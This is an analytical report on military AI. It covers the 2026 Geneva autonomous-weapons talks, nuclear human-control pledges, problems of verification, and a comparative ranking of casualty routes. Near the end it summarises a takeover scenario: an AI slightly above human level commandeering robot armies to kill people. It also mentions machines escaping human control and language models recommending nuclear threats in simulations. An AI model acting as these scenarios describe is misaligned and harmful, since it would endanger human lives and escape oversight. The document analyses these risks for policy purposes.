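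Some military leads have lasted for decades. European armies with machine guns kept their advantage in much of Africa because their opponents had no factories to make such guns. American stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, and China fielded its own more than 30 years later. Leads last longest when copying requires an industry that the rival lacks. China has a large arms industry and its AI models are only months behind American ones, so a lasting American lead seems unlikely in software, though it is more plausible in the most advanced chips.

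A short lead can still be useful. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan within a month of its first nuclear test, but Japan had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Against a nuclear power, a lead of a few months would be much less useful unless it allowed the leading country to destroy or block nearly all of its rival's missiles. The leading country would also have to build and deploy the weapons to do this before its lead ran out.

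## Attempts at rules: the Geneva conference and pledges on nuclear launch

Governments that fear falling behind in military AI could agree on limits instead of racing. In November 2026, 128 states had a chance to begin by limiting autonomous weapons at a conference in Geneva. These states belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with five protocols on particular dangers, such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

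### What the experts agreed in September

Experts from the member states had met for 30 days over three years to write "elements of an instrument". "Instrument" is deliberately vague, since it could mean a treaty or a mere declaration. The experts adopted the text by consensus on 4 September, and their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised it a week later, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text describes what counts as an autonomous weapon, confirms that the laws of war apply, requires human control and judgement, lists precautions and deals with accountability.

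An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), described a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explains that under the final version a weapon counts because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. It also counts if people name only a type of target and the software finds examples, but apparently not if people choose the specific targets, such as a particular formation. The Swedish drone that ranked the vehicles inside a mapped area would therefore count, while the quadcopters that an operator sent at one tank in Maryland would count only if their software could also have chosen the tank. Maven seems to fall outside the description because officers formally select every target.

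The prohibitions add little to existing law, which already bans weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians or that cause needless suffering. Türkiye stated for the record that "must" in these paragraphs only reflects duties states already have. The restrictions are more specific. They require people to exercise enough control and judgement to comply with the law, and to be able to understand how the weapon will behave and what effects it will have. Türkiye does not take this to require constant direct control, and the Italian delegate said that people could exercise control indirectly.

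Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that limits the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). The French delegate also regretted the lack of rules on legal reviews of modified weapons and on systems that change their own mission parameters. The United States agreed that modifications needed more discussion. The lack of rules on modifications is a serious gap, because an army can change a drone's software far more often than its hardware.

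Even a stronger text might not have prevented the worst uses of drones. Deliberately massacring civilians is already a crime, so a treaty would help mainly by keeping the weapons scarce. The chair's summary contains no limit on numbers. The convention also applies only to armed conflicts, so a government that sent drones against its own people in peacetime could argue that the rules didn't apply.

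### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In October, 50 states including Ireland, France, Germany and Brazil called for a strict mandate to negotiate. The Irish-led group wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Twenty-five days is almost as many as the experts had in the previous three years.

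Estimates of support for binding rules vary with the question asked. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument and over 70 that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Halfway through the conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. It estimates that only about a dozen countries oppose the idea.

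In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in detail how that majority lost. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold reports that most states then backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday the draft briefly referred to a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain.

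At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text said only that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument. According to the legal news site Jurist, states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The compromise commits states to producing a text, which another round of discussion would not have done. But the United States and Russia have given up very little, since they can still block a treaty in 2028.

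### Why the United States and Russia refused

The United States had proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding text. It argued that governments can adopt and update such a text faster than a treaty as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it applies only to countries that ratify it. It also said that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians and that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

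The five years weaken the argument about speed. The second objection applies to nearly every treaty. The claim about civilians deserves more weight, because a weapon that recognises an ambulance could avoid firing on it. But most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which would allow such software if it works. The drones that proposed attacks on white pickups are a reason to require proof that the software works before allowing it.

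Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully covers weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It has also objected that phrases such as "meaningful human control" have no clear definition in international law. That is a fair complaint about the drafting, though states usually settle definitions through negotiation. Løvold heard that the Russian delegation said it had no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

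Other governments had reservations. India didn't want rules that stigmatised new technology, and Türkiye opposed any step towards a binding instrument. Britain did not join the Irish-led call. China committed to neither side, saying only that it hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate".

Løvold thinks states that want a treaty should now write one elsewhere. Other governments did the same when they negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008 without the great powers. The mine ban helped reduce the trade in mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave. A similar drone treaty could stigmatise the weapons and limit who sells them, but it would not bind the countries most likely to fight each other with large swarms.

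### Promises about nuclear launch

The great powers have been more willing to make promises about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this statement and others:

| Government | Date | Commitment |
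|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| United States and China | November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| China | November 2025 | Humans must "take the ultimate responsibility", with weapons "under human control" |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
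| United States | May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia | 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) |

France made a joint commitment with Britain and the United States in 2022, and Pakistan supports the principle.

The Biden-Xi statement covers only the final decision. A president still controls that decision even when acting on a warning that software has misread or choosing from three options that software has drafted. Perimeter would probably meet this standard too, since an officer apparently had to make the final choice.

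The American wording is broader because "informing" a decision includes warning and advice. But an analyst who approves a combined score without seeing that the sensors disagree could satisfy the pledge. China's wording is even weaker, since a leader can be responsible for a decision he barely examined. Russia's wording does not specify what else may play a role.

According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are not discussing how to put the principle into practice. If no government intended to automate a launch, none had to change its plans to make these promises. The promises may still have some value, because an official who opposes automated launch in ten years can point out that it would break the country's word.

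States without nuclear weapons have asked for more. In late 2025, over 110 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, while the United States and Russia voted against it. General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, but no single country can block them. This is also why the Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons could win the support of 163 states in 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) while the Geneva conference stalled over one verb.

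On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI in command systems as well as in the final decision (95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026). All nine nuclear powers boycotted the conference. At a forum linked to it, speakers warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). The nuclear powers' pledges don't address this concern.

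### The trouble with inspecting software

Nuclear arms control depends on things that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked alike, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No equivalent measurement would show an inspector what harm an AI system might do.

Suppose a treaty banned software that selects targets, and a country had secretly installed it on 5 per cent of its 10,000 drones. If inspectors checked 59 drones at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding the software on at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). But if they found nothing, the country could install it on all 10,000 the following week. Inspections work well when cheating takes longer than the gap between visits. That is true of missile silos, which take months to build, but not of software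 that can be copied to a drone in minutes.

Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a single line. At the next visit they could check whether the drone still carried that version. But the owner could switch versions between visits, and an army at war may have legitimate reasons to update its software every week. The army would also have to show inspectors how its drones find targets, information that would help an enemy fool the drones.

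The problem is worse from a distance, since an autonomous drone may look just like a remotely piloted one. Radio signals offer a clue, but a drone that sends none might still be piloted through a fibre-optic cable. A state could release the drone's records afterwards to show that a human approved the attack, but its enemy might suspect that it had forged them.

The nuclear pledges are even harder to verify. An inspector at a command post could count the officers and see that a launch requires two keys. But to find out how software had shaped the information on the officers' screens, the inspector would need access to some of the country's most secret systems. No nuclear power is likely to allow that, because what the inspector learned could help an enemy attack those systems.

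### Agreements that rivals can check

Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for formal limits on military AI. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without requiring anyone to give up a weapon. Several Cold War agreements of this kind dealt with behaviour each side could observe for itself.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters at sea. Ships were not to simulate attacks on one another, for example by aiming guns, and officers from both navies met every year to go over incidents. A similar agreement could set a minimum distance between uncrewed vessels and warships, or require drones near a border to broadcast who owns them. These rules would apply to what the machine did, whether a person or a program was steering. This seems the most promising model for avoiding a flash battle, though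 such an agreement would probably lapse once a war had started.

Advance notice of tests is also easy to check. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow tell each other at least 24 hours before they launch a long-range ballistic missile. States could do the same for large swarm exercises, and a rival that saw one without notice would know somebody had broken the agreement. But states can also test targeting software on recorded video in an office, where satellites can't see it.

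Hotlines need no inspectors. During the Cuban crisis of 1962, Washington took about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages, and the American and Soviet governments set up a direct link the next year. A president could use a hotline to explain that a drone had malfunctioned, but not to interrupt an exchange that lasts ten seconds. A hotline also works only if somebody answers. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

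Limits on numbers work best for large weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let inspectors visit bases to count them. It expired in February 2026. States could also limit large uncrewed aircraft or the vessels that hunt submarines. A limit on small drones would be nearly impossible to check in a country that makes over a million a year and sells the same motors to hobbyists. A cap on vessels that hunt submarines may do more to protect nuclear forces than any rule about the vessels' software, because following many submarines at once takes many vessels.

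### When a supplier says no

Companies can also set limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to make its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic accepted most military work but refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It considered current models too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do.

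On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon then moved to declare the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said it contained similar limits. But the clause on autonomous weapons that OpenAI published applied only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit such weapons. The Pentagon is rewriting the directive that governs them, and OpenAI's limit could disappear if the policy it depends on changes.

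The Pentagon was reasonably concerned that an army can't plan around a supplier that might withdraw during a war, and that voters can't remove a company's directors. But the dispute shows how little one company can do alone. Its refusal affects one government, which can turn to a competitor or to a model that anyone can download. If all the leading suppliers insisted on the same terms, the Pentagon would find it harder to replace them, although China's armed forces would still have Chinese suppliers.

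### Which weapons research the law covers

The older weapons treaties already cover some AI-aided research because they ban weapons by intended purpose as well as by name. A new nerve agent designed by software is illegal if a state develops it to poison people, even if no inspector has heard of it.

| Research | Main rule | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | The 1993 convention bans their development | The OPCW inspects declared plants |
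| Biological weapons | The 1972 convention bans their development | No inspectorate |
| Nuclear weapons | The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most states from making them, but not the five recognised nuclear powers | Inspectors track nuclear material, mainly in states without the bomb |
| Missiles and drones | No general ban on development | Nothing, apart from visible tests |
| Codebreaking | No treaty restricts it | Nothing |

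Even the two broad bans do not clearly cover the earliest stage of weapons work, which is the stage that AI shortens most. Both prohibit states from "developing" weapons, but neither expressly mentions research. Depending on its owner's intent, a list of toxic molecules on a computer could be the start of a weapons programme, a study of antidotes or a warning to the public like the one from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals.

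For the recognised nuclear powers, the main restraint is on testing. A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and although it has never entered into force, only North Korea has tested a bomb this century. The treaty does not ban simulations, and if AI makes them more accurate, a country could have more confidence in a new warhead design without setting off an explosion that foreign sensors would detect.

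Conventional weapons are subject to a weaker check. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to examine whether a new weapon would be legal to use. Each government does this for itself and can keep the result secret. The United States never joined but conducts its own reviews. These legal reviews are also poorly suited to AI that tracks submarines. Following a submarine through international waters is legal, and lawyers don't have to consider whether it will frighten the other side into firing first.

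## How the routes compare in severity and timing

Governments can't limit every military use of AI at once, so it helps to know which uses could kill the most people and which could do so soonest. The table compares six routes to large-scale damage. The second column gives the highest tier of deaths each route could plausibly reach, which is often far above the most likely result. Warning time is the time between the first clear sign of danger and the deaths.

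| Route | Highest plausible tier | What exists now | What is missing | Warning time | Strongest restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass drone attack | Over ten thousand | Mass production, terminal guidance | Cheap drones that find people unaided, transport | Weeks of preparation, then hours | Little to gain from massacring a foreign city |
| Conventional war widened by autonomous weapons | Over a million | Attack drones, small swarms, AI targeting | Large swarms, proof that autonomy makes leaders readier to fight | Days to months | The cost of attacking a well-armed defender |
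| Nuclear war through false warning or bad advice | Over a hundred million | Targeting software, chatbots that officers can consult | Any known AI adviser on nuclear use | 10 to 30 minutes | People who check the alarm against other sensors |
| Nuclear war through threatened forces | Over a hundred million | Drones that can reach bombers, AI that searches radar images | A way to find nearly all submarines and launchers | Years to adapt, minutes in an attack | Surviving weapons can retaliate |
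| Chemical or biological attack | Over ten thousand for chemicals, over a hundred million for a contagious disease | Software that designs toxic molecules and proteins | Faster testing, production and delivery | Minutes for gas, days or weeks for disease | States fear infecting themselves, small groups lack skill |
| Preventive war over a lead in AI | Over a hundred million if it turns nuclear | Rivalry, data centres that are easy to find | A lead that looks both decisive and lasting | Weeks or months | Nuclear retaliation |

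### Evidence on the death tolls

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) puts the death toll of the Second World War at about 80 million. Even that war falls just short of the highest tier. The Korean War killed perhaps two to three million people, and most wars since 1945 have killed far fewer, so the middle tier is plausible for a long war between major powers but not for a border clash.

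Diseases have killed on a similar scale. Estimates for the influenza pandemic of 1918 run from 17 million to 100 million deaths, and a common figure is 50 million, or nearly 3 per cent of the people then alive. The same share today would be over 200 million, though many of the victims in 1918 died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors can now treat with antibiotics. The World Health Organization attributed about 15 million deaths to Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021. These pandemics show that a disease can reach the highest tier, but they do not show that anyone could design one that would.

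The highest death estimates are for nuclear war, mainly because of famine. In scenarios modelled in 2022 by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues, burning cities send soot above the weather, where rain can't wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for years and crops fail. In the smallest war they considered, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons of roughly the size used on Hiroshima. About 27 million people die directly, and two years later the world's harvest leaves some 255 million without food. In a war between the United States and Russia, about 360 million die directly. *Extinction of the human species* gives the study's totals as over two billion possible deaths for a larger war between India and Pakistan and over five billion for the American-Russian war.

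Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes five billion deaths as a worst case. The model assumes that countries stop trading food, which seems likely in a panic but might not last. It also can't predict how well people would switch to other crops, or how many farms would lose fuel and fertiliser.

The main dispute is about soot. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos predicted that fires would produce less of it and send less of it high enough to affect the climate. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that since the 1980s university scientists have mostly expected severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a strong nuclear posture has shaped their judgement, but concedes that neither side has been politically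 neutral. The possible bias is a reason to examine the laboratories' work closely, but it doesn't show which side's model of a burning city is right.

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed the research but did not settle the matter. It finds the greatest uncertainty in the first and last steps, the fires and how societies would respond, and notes that uncertainty accumulates from each step to the next. A United Nations panel plans to report in 2027.

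The answer also affects deterrence. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a country that destroyed its enemy without suffering retaliation might still starve afterwards, an idea scientists now call "self-assured destruction". But missile silos and submarines contain much less to burn than cities, so the fear of famine may do least to deter attacks on an opponent's weapons, the attacks that better tracking would make more tempting.

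### What forecasters expect

Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. They asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill "more than 10 million humans" within a five-year period by 2045. The table compares the answers with those from other surveys.

| Question | Asked in | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
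|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | March–May 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons cut the world's population by a tenth or more by 2100 | June–October 2022 | 8% | 4% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | June–October 2022 | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | June–October 2022 | 3% | 0.38% |
| A nuclear attack occurs within ten years | 2005 | 20% | not asked |

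The two AI figures come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which quotes The Economist. In the forecasting tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

The forecasts behind these medians vary widely. In the 2024 survey, a quarter of the experts put the probability at 1 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 18.5 per cent or more. The median among 401 members of the public was 10 per cent. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) treats disagreement between forecasters and experts as a rough measure of how uncertain such forecasts are, and by that measure they are very uncertain.

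Models don't narrow the range of estimates much. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper about what people could eat after a catastrophe, cites two models in which full-scale nuclear war has about a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. That compounds to 19 per cent between 2024 and 2045, nearly four times the median expert's figure for an event that need not be as severe.

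Superforecasters may deserve more trust because of their record, but that record comes from questions that could be checked within about a year. The 2005 experts gave a 20 per cent chance to an attack that didn't happen. That is weak evidence that they were wrong, since an event with a 20 per cent chance usually doesn't happen.

Asked about particular events, experts thought that a nuclear launch by a state that wrongly believed it was under attack would triple the risk of a catastrophe. Somebody who started at 5 per cent would move to 15 per cent, and so would still expect fewer than ten million deaths. The median forecast did not change if missile submarines became easier to detect. This counts somewhat against the fears about hidden forces, although many participants thought easier detection would matter and disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk.

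### Why no figure isolates AI's share

None of these questions measures the danger from military AI in the intermediate term. The nuclear questions include wars in which AI plays no part. The AI questions include machines that escape human control, and respondents answered them before the first war with large-scale AI targeting. Forecasts specifically about autonomous weapons concern much smaller events. For example, Founders Pledge cited a forecast of the chance of an autonomous assassination by 2025, and none occurred by then.

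The closest thing to a figure for AI comes from Williams and colleagues, who asked experts and superforecasters how much various policies would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought a policy called "AI risk assessment" would cut the risk by a fifth, and the median superforecaster said 7 per cent. But these are estimates of how much risk one policy would remove, and AI could add much more than any assessment removes.

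The effect is too small to observe, so a better survey question wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.25 per cent a year without military AI and 0.30 per cent with it. AI would account for a sixth of the risk, but that is one extra war every 2,000 years on average. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* finds that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty, and that analysts often don't know whether a proposed remedy would help or harm.

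Causes also overlap. If a war would happen only with both a false alarm from an AI system and a frightened president, removing either would prevent it. Each therefore counts as 100 per cent responsible, so their shares add up to 200 per cent.

### An illustrative ranking

Analysts can still break each route into steps and see which ones matter most. The table below does this with invented numbers. It gives the chance that an occasion arises within ten years, such as a serious AI error during a crisis between nuclear powers, and the chance that the occasion leads to mass killing. Multiplying both chances by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths, so a one in a thousand chance of a million deaths counts as 1,000. The last column is the square root of the product of the low and high figures, a common way to find the middle of a very wide range.

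| Route | Occasion arises | It leads to mass killing | Deaths if it does | Expected deaths | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False warning or bad advice | 2–20% | 0.1–2% | 1 million–1 billion | 20–4 million | 8,900 |
| Threatened nuclear forces | 1–10% | 0.1–4% | 1 million–1 billion | 10–4 million | 6,300 |
| Widened conventional war | 0.5–5% | 10–40% | 100,000–10 million | 50–200,000 | 3,200 |
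| Preventive war | 0.1–5% | 2–20% | 10,000–100 million | 0.2–1 million | 450 |
| Mass drone attack | 0.1–5% | 20–50% | 10,000–200,000 | 2–5,000 | 100 |
| Chemical or biological attack | 0.1–10% | 0.1–5% | 10,000–100 million | 0.01–500,000 | 70 |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that using a single formula for every route can hide important differences between them. The ranking is fragile because the middle estimates for the top three routes are within a factor of three of one another, while the range for each route spans a factor of at least 2,500.

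The order of the routes depends on the dispute about soot. If a nuclear war kills at most 100 million people and famine doesn't follow, the middle estimates for the two nuclear routes fall to about 2,800 and 2,000, and conventional war ranks first.

The choice of average matters as much. If the low and high figures are equally likely, the average is about half the high one. That gives two million for each nuclear route, 500,000 for preventive war, 250,000 for chemical or biological attack, 100,000 for conventional war and 2,500 for drones. Chemical and biological attack rises from last place to fourth, and conventional war drops from third to fifth. People who worry most about the worst case can therefore set different priorities from people who plan for the typical case, even if both accept every number in the table.

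If a government instead ranks the routes by how likely each is to kill at least ten thousand people, a mass drone attack moves from fifth place to second. The midpoints of the first two links give a probability of 0.3 per cent for conventional war, 0.2 per cent for a mass drone attack and less than 0.05 per cent for each of the other routes.

Chemical and biological attack ranks low on the assumption that small groups will remain incompetent. If AI gave a sect the skill of a state laboratory, an attack's chance of success might rise to one half. With a 2 per cent chance that somebody tries and a million deaths if they succeed, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, more than any middle estimate in the table.

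The table also leaves out any harm that AI prevents. Software that recognised sunlit clouds, for example, might prevent more false alarms than it caused, which would make the net figure for warning systems negative.

### Which dangers arrive first

Armies already have terminal guidance, drones that search for radars, and software that produces target lists faster than people did. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, reports that several countries use decision-support systems in military operations and argues that the speed of these systems is making human judgement increasingly peripheral. Her claim is too strong for 2026, when people still ordered the strikes on Iran, but her concern about judgement is consistent with what officials have said about Minab.

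Companies, researchers and armed forces have demonstrated other abilities that no army is known to use in real operations. Turchin mentions an American test in which planes released a swarm of 103 small drones, but in 2026 no Western swarm that carried weapons or had realistic targets had more than 11 drones. Language models have recommended nuclear threats in simulated crises, one program has listed thousands of toxic molecules, and AI has found weaknesses in cryptography.

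The rest is conjecture. Nobody has demonstrated software that can track all of a rival's submarines, a pathogen that spares the attacker's population, or a lead in AI that lasts long enough to win a war. No two automated forces are known to have escalated against each other faster than their commanders could react.

A wider conventional war is the nearest danger because it needs little that armies lack. Bad advice in a nuclear crisis could come almost as soon, since a staff officer could get it from an existing chatbot, like the analyst who asked one about a Chinese ship. A drone massacre probably comes next, most likely inside a country whose government has the drones nearby. Disarming strikes and reliable biological weapons look much further off because they require physical testing or huge numbers of sensors.

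Governments may fear these threats in a different order. A government could disperse its launchers or shorten its decision time because it expects its rival to be able to find the launchers in ten years. Chemical and biological attacks are also hard to place in the order, because one skilled person with access to a laboratory could act long before most groups can.

### Do drones matter only if general AI is late?

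One of Turchin's four conditions for a global drone catastrophe was that superintelligence would arrive at least several years after small, cheap drones could navigate as well as a self-driving car. Otherwise the more powerful technology would overtake the drones. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly argue that computer viruses become more dangerous the longer superintelligence is delayed and the more robots there are to infect.

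Progress in 2026 suggests that the window for drones is narrower than Turchin expected, because reasoning software has improved faster than cheap machines that fly and recognise objects. General models found new attacks on cryptographic methods, while drones in a Pentagon trial couldn't reliably tell a civilian pickup from a target.

How much this matters depends on the tier of deaths. Suppose one country makes 1.5 million drones a year, as Russia reportedly did, stores them all and doubles its output every two years, the growth rate that Turchin cites for consumer drones. At the earlier estimate of about 13 drones per death, it would have enough to kill a million people after about four years and a hundred million after about 16. Building one drone for each of ten billion people would take 22 years. Reaching the highest tier therefore nearly requires general AI to arrive late, while the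 lower tiers need only a few years.

Better AI could also shorten these times, because Turchin expects automated engineering and factories to make drones cheaper. Turchin also notes that an AI slightly above human level might not have time to build its own weapons and might use existing robot armies instead. It would need only a simple program that repeatedly finds and kills humans. On this argument, an early general AI leaves less time to build drones but makes existing ones more dangerous.

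### How one route leads to another

The six routes affect one another, so analysts cannot just add up their risks. A conventional war makes every nuclear alarm more believable. In the earlier warning example, a crisis raised the chance that an alarm was real from 1 to 91 per cent. Autonomous weapons that start a crisis could therefore contribute to a nuclear war even if the warning system uses no AI.

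The survey by Williams and colleagues allows a rough estimate of this effect. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030 and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. An overall forecast of 5 per cent would then imply 11.5 per cent with an invasion and about 2.8 per cent without one. If AI raised the chance of an invasion from 25 to 30 per cent, the overall forecast would rise to about 5.4 per cent. Williams and colleagues caution that such answers don't measure cause and effect, since an invasion might also be a sign of relations that were already dangerous. If cheap drones help Taiwan defend itself, AI could instead lower the forecast.

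Drones could also lead to a preventive war. Turchin suggests that a nuclear power without drone swarms might attack first for fear that a rival's drones would disarm it. Operation Spiderweb makes this fear easier to understand, although it destroyed only a small part of Russia's nuclear force. Secret research could also provoke a preventive war, even if no drones were deployed.

In a world war, the weapons might complement one another, though this is speculative. Turchin expects nuclear weapons to destroy cities and bunkers, diseases to spread to remote places, and drones to hunt people in between. Survivors would find it harder to protect themselves, because a shelter that keeps out drones may not keep out disease, and people who scatter to avoid infection lose the protection of a defended town.

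The cases also share a weakness in how people check machines. Having a human present mattered less than whether that person had information from another source. Petrov could ask other operators what they saw. The officers who planned to intercept the Chinese ship had a report that didn't show where it came from, and the people who approved the strike on Minab didn't see a correction stored in another system.

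AI can remove this protection without anyone deciding to give it up. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors will together miss 1%. If both rely on the same software and miss the same errors, they will together miss 10%. An army that uses one program to read its sensors, assess the threat and propose a response could face ten times as many uncaught errors as it would with independent checks, even if its procedures and staffing haven't changed.
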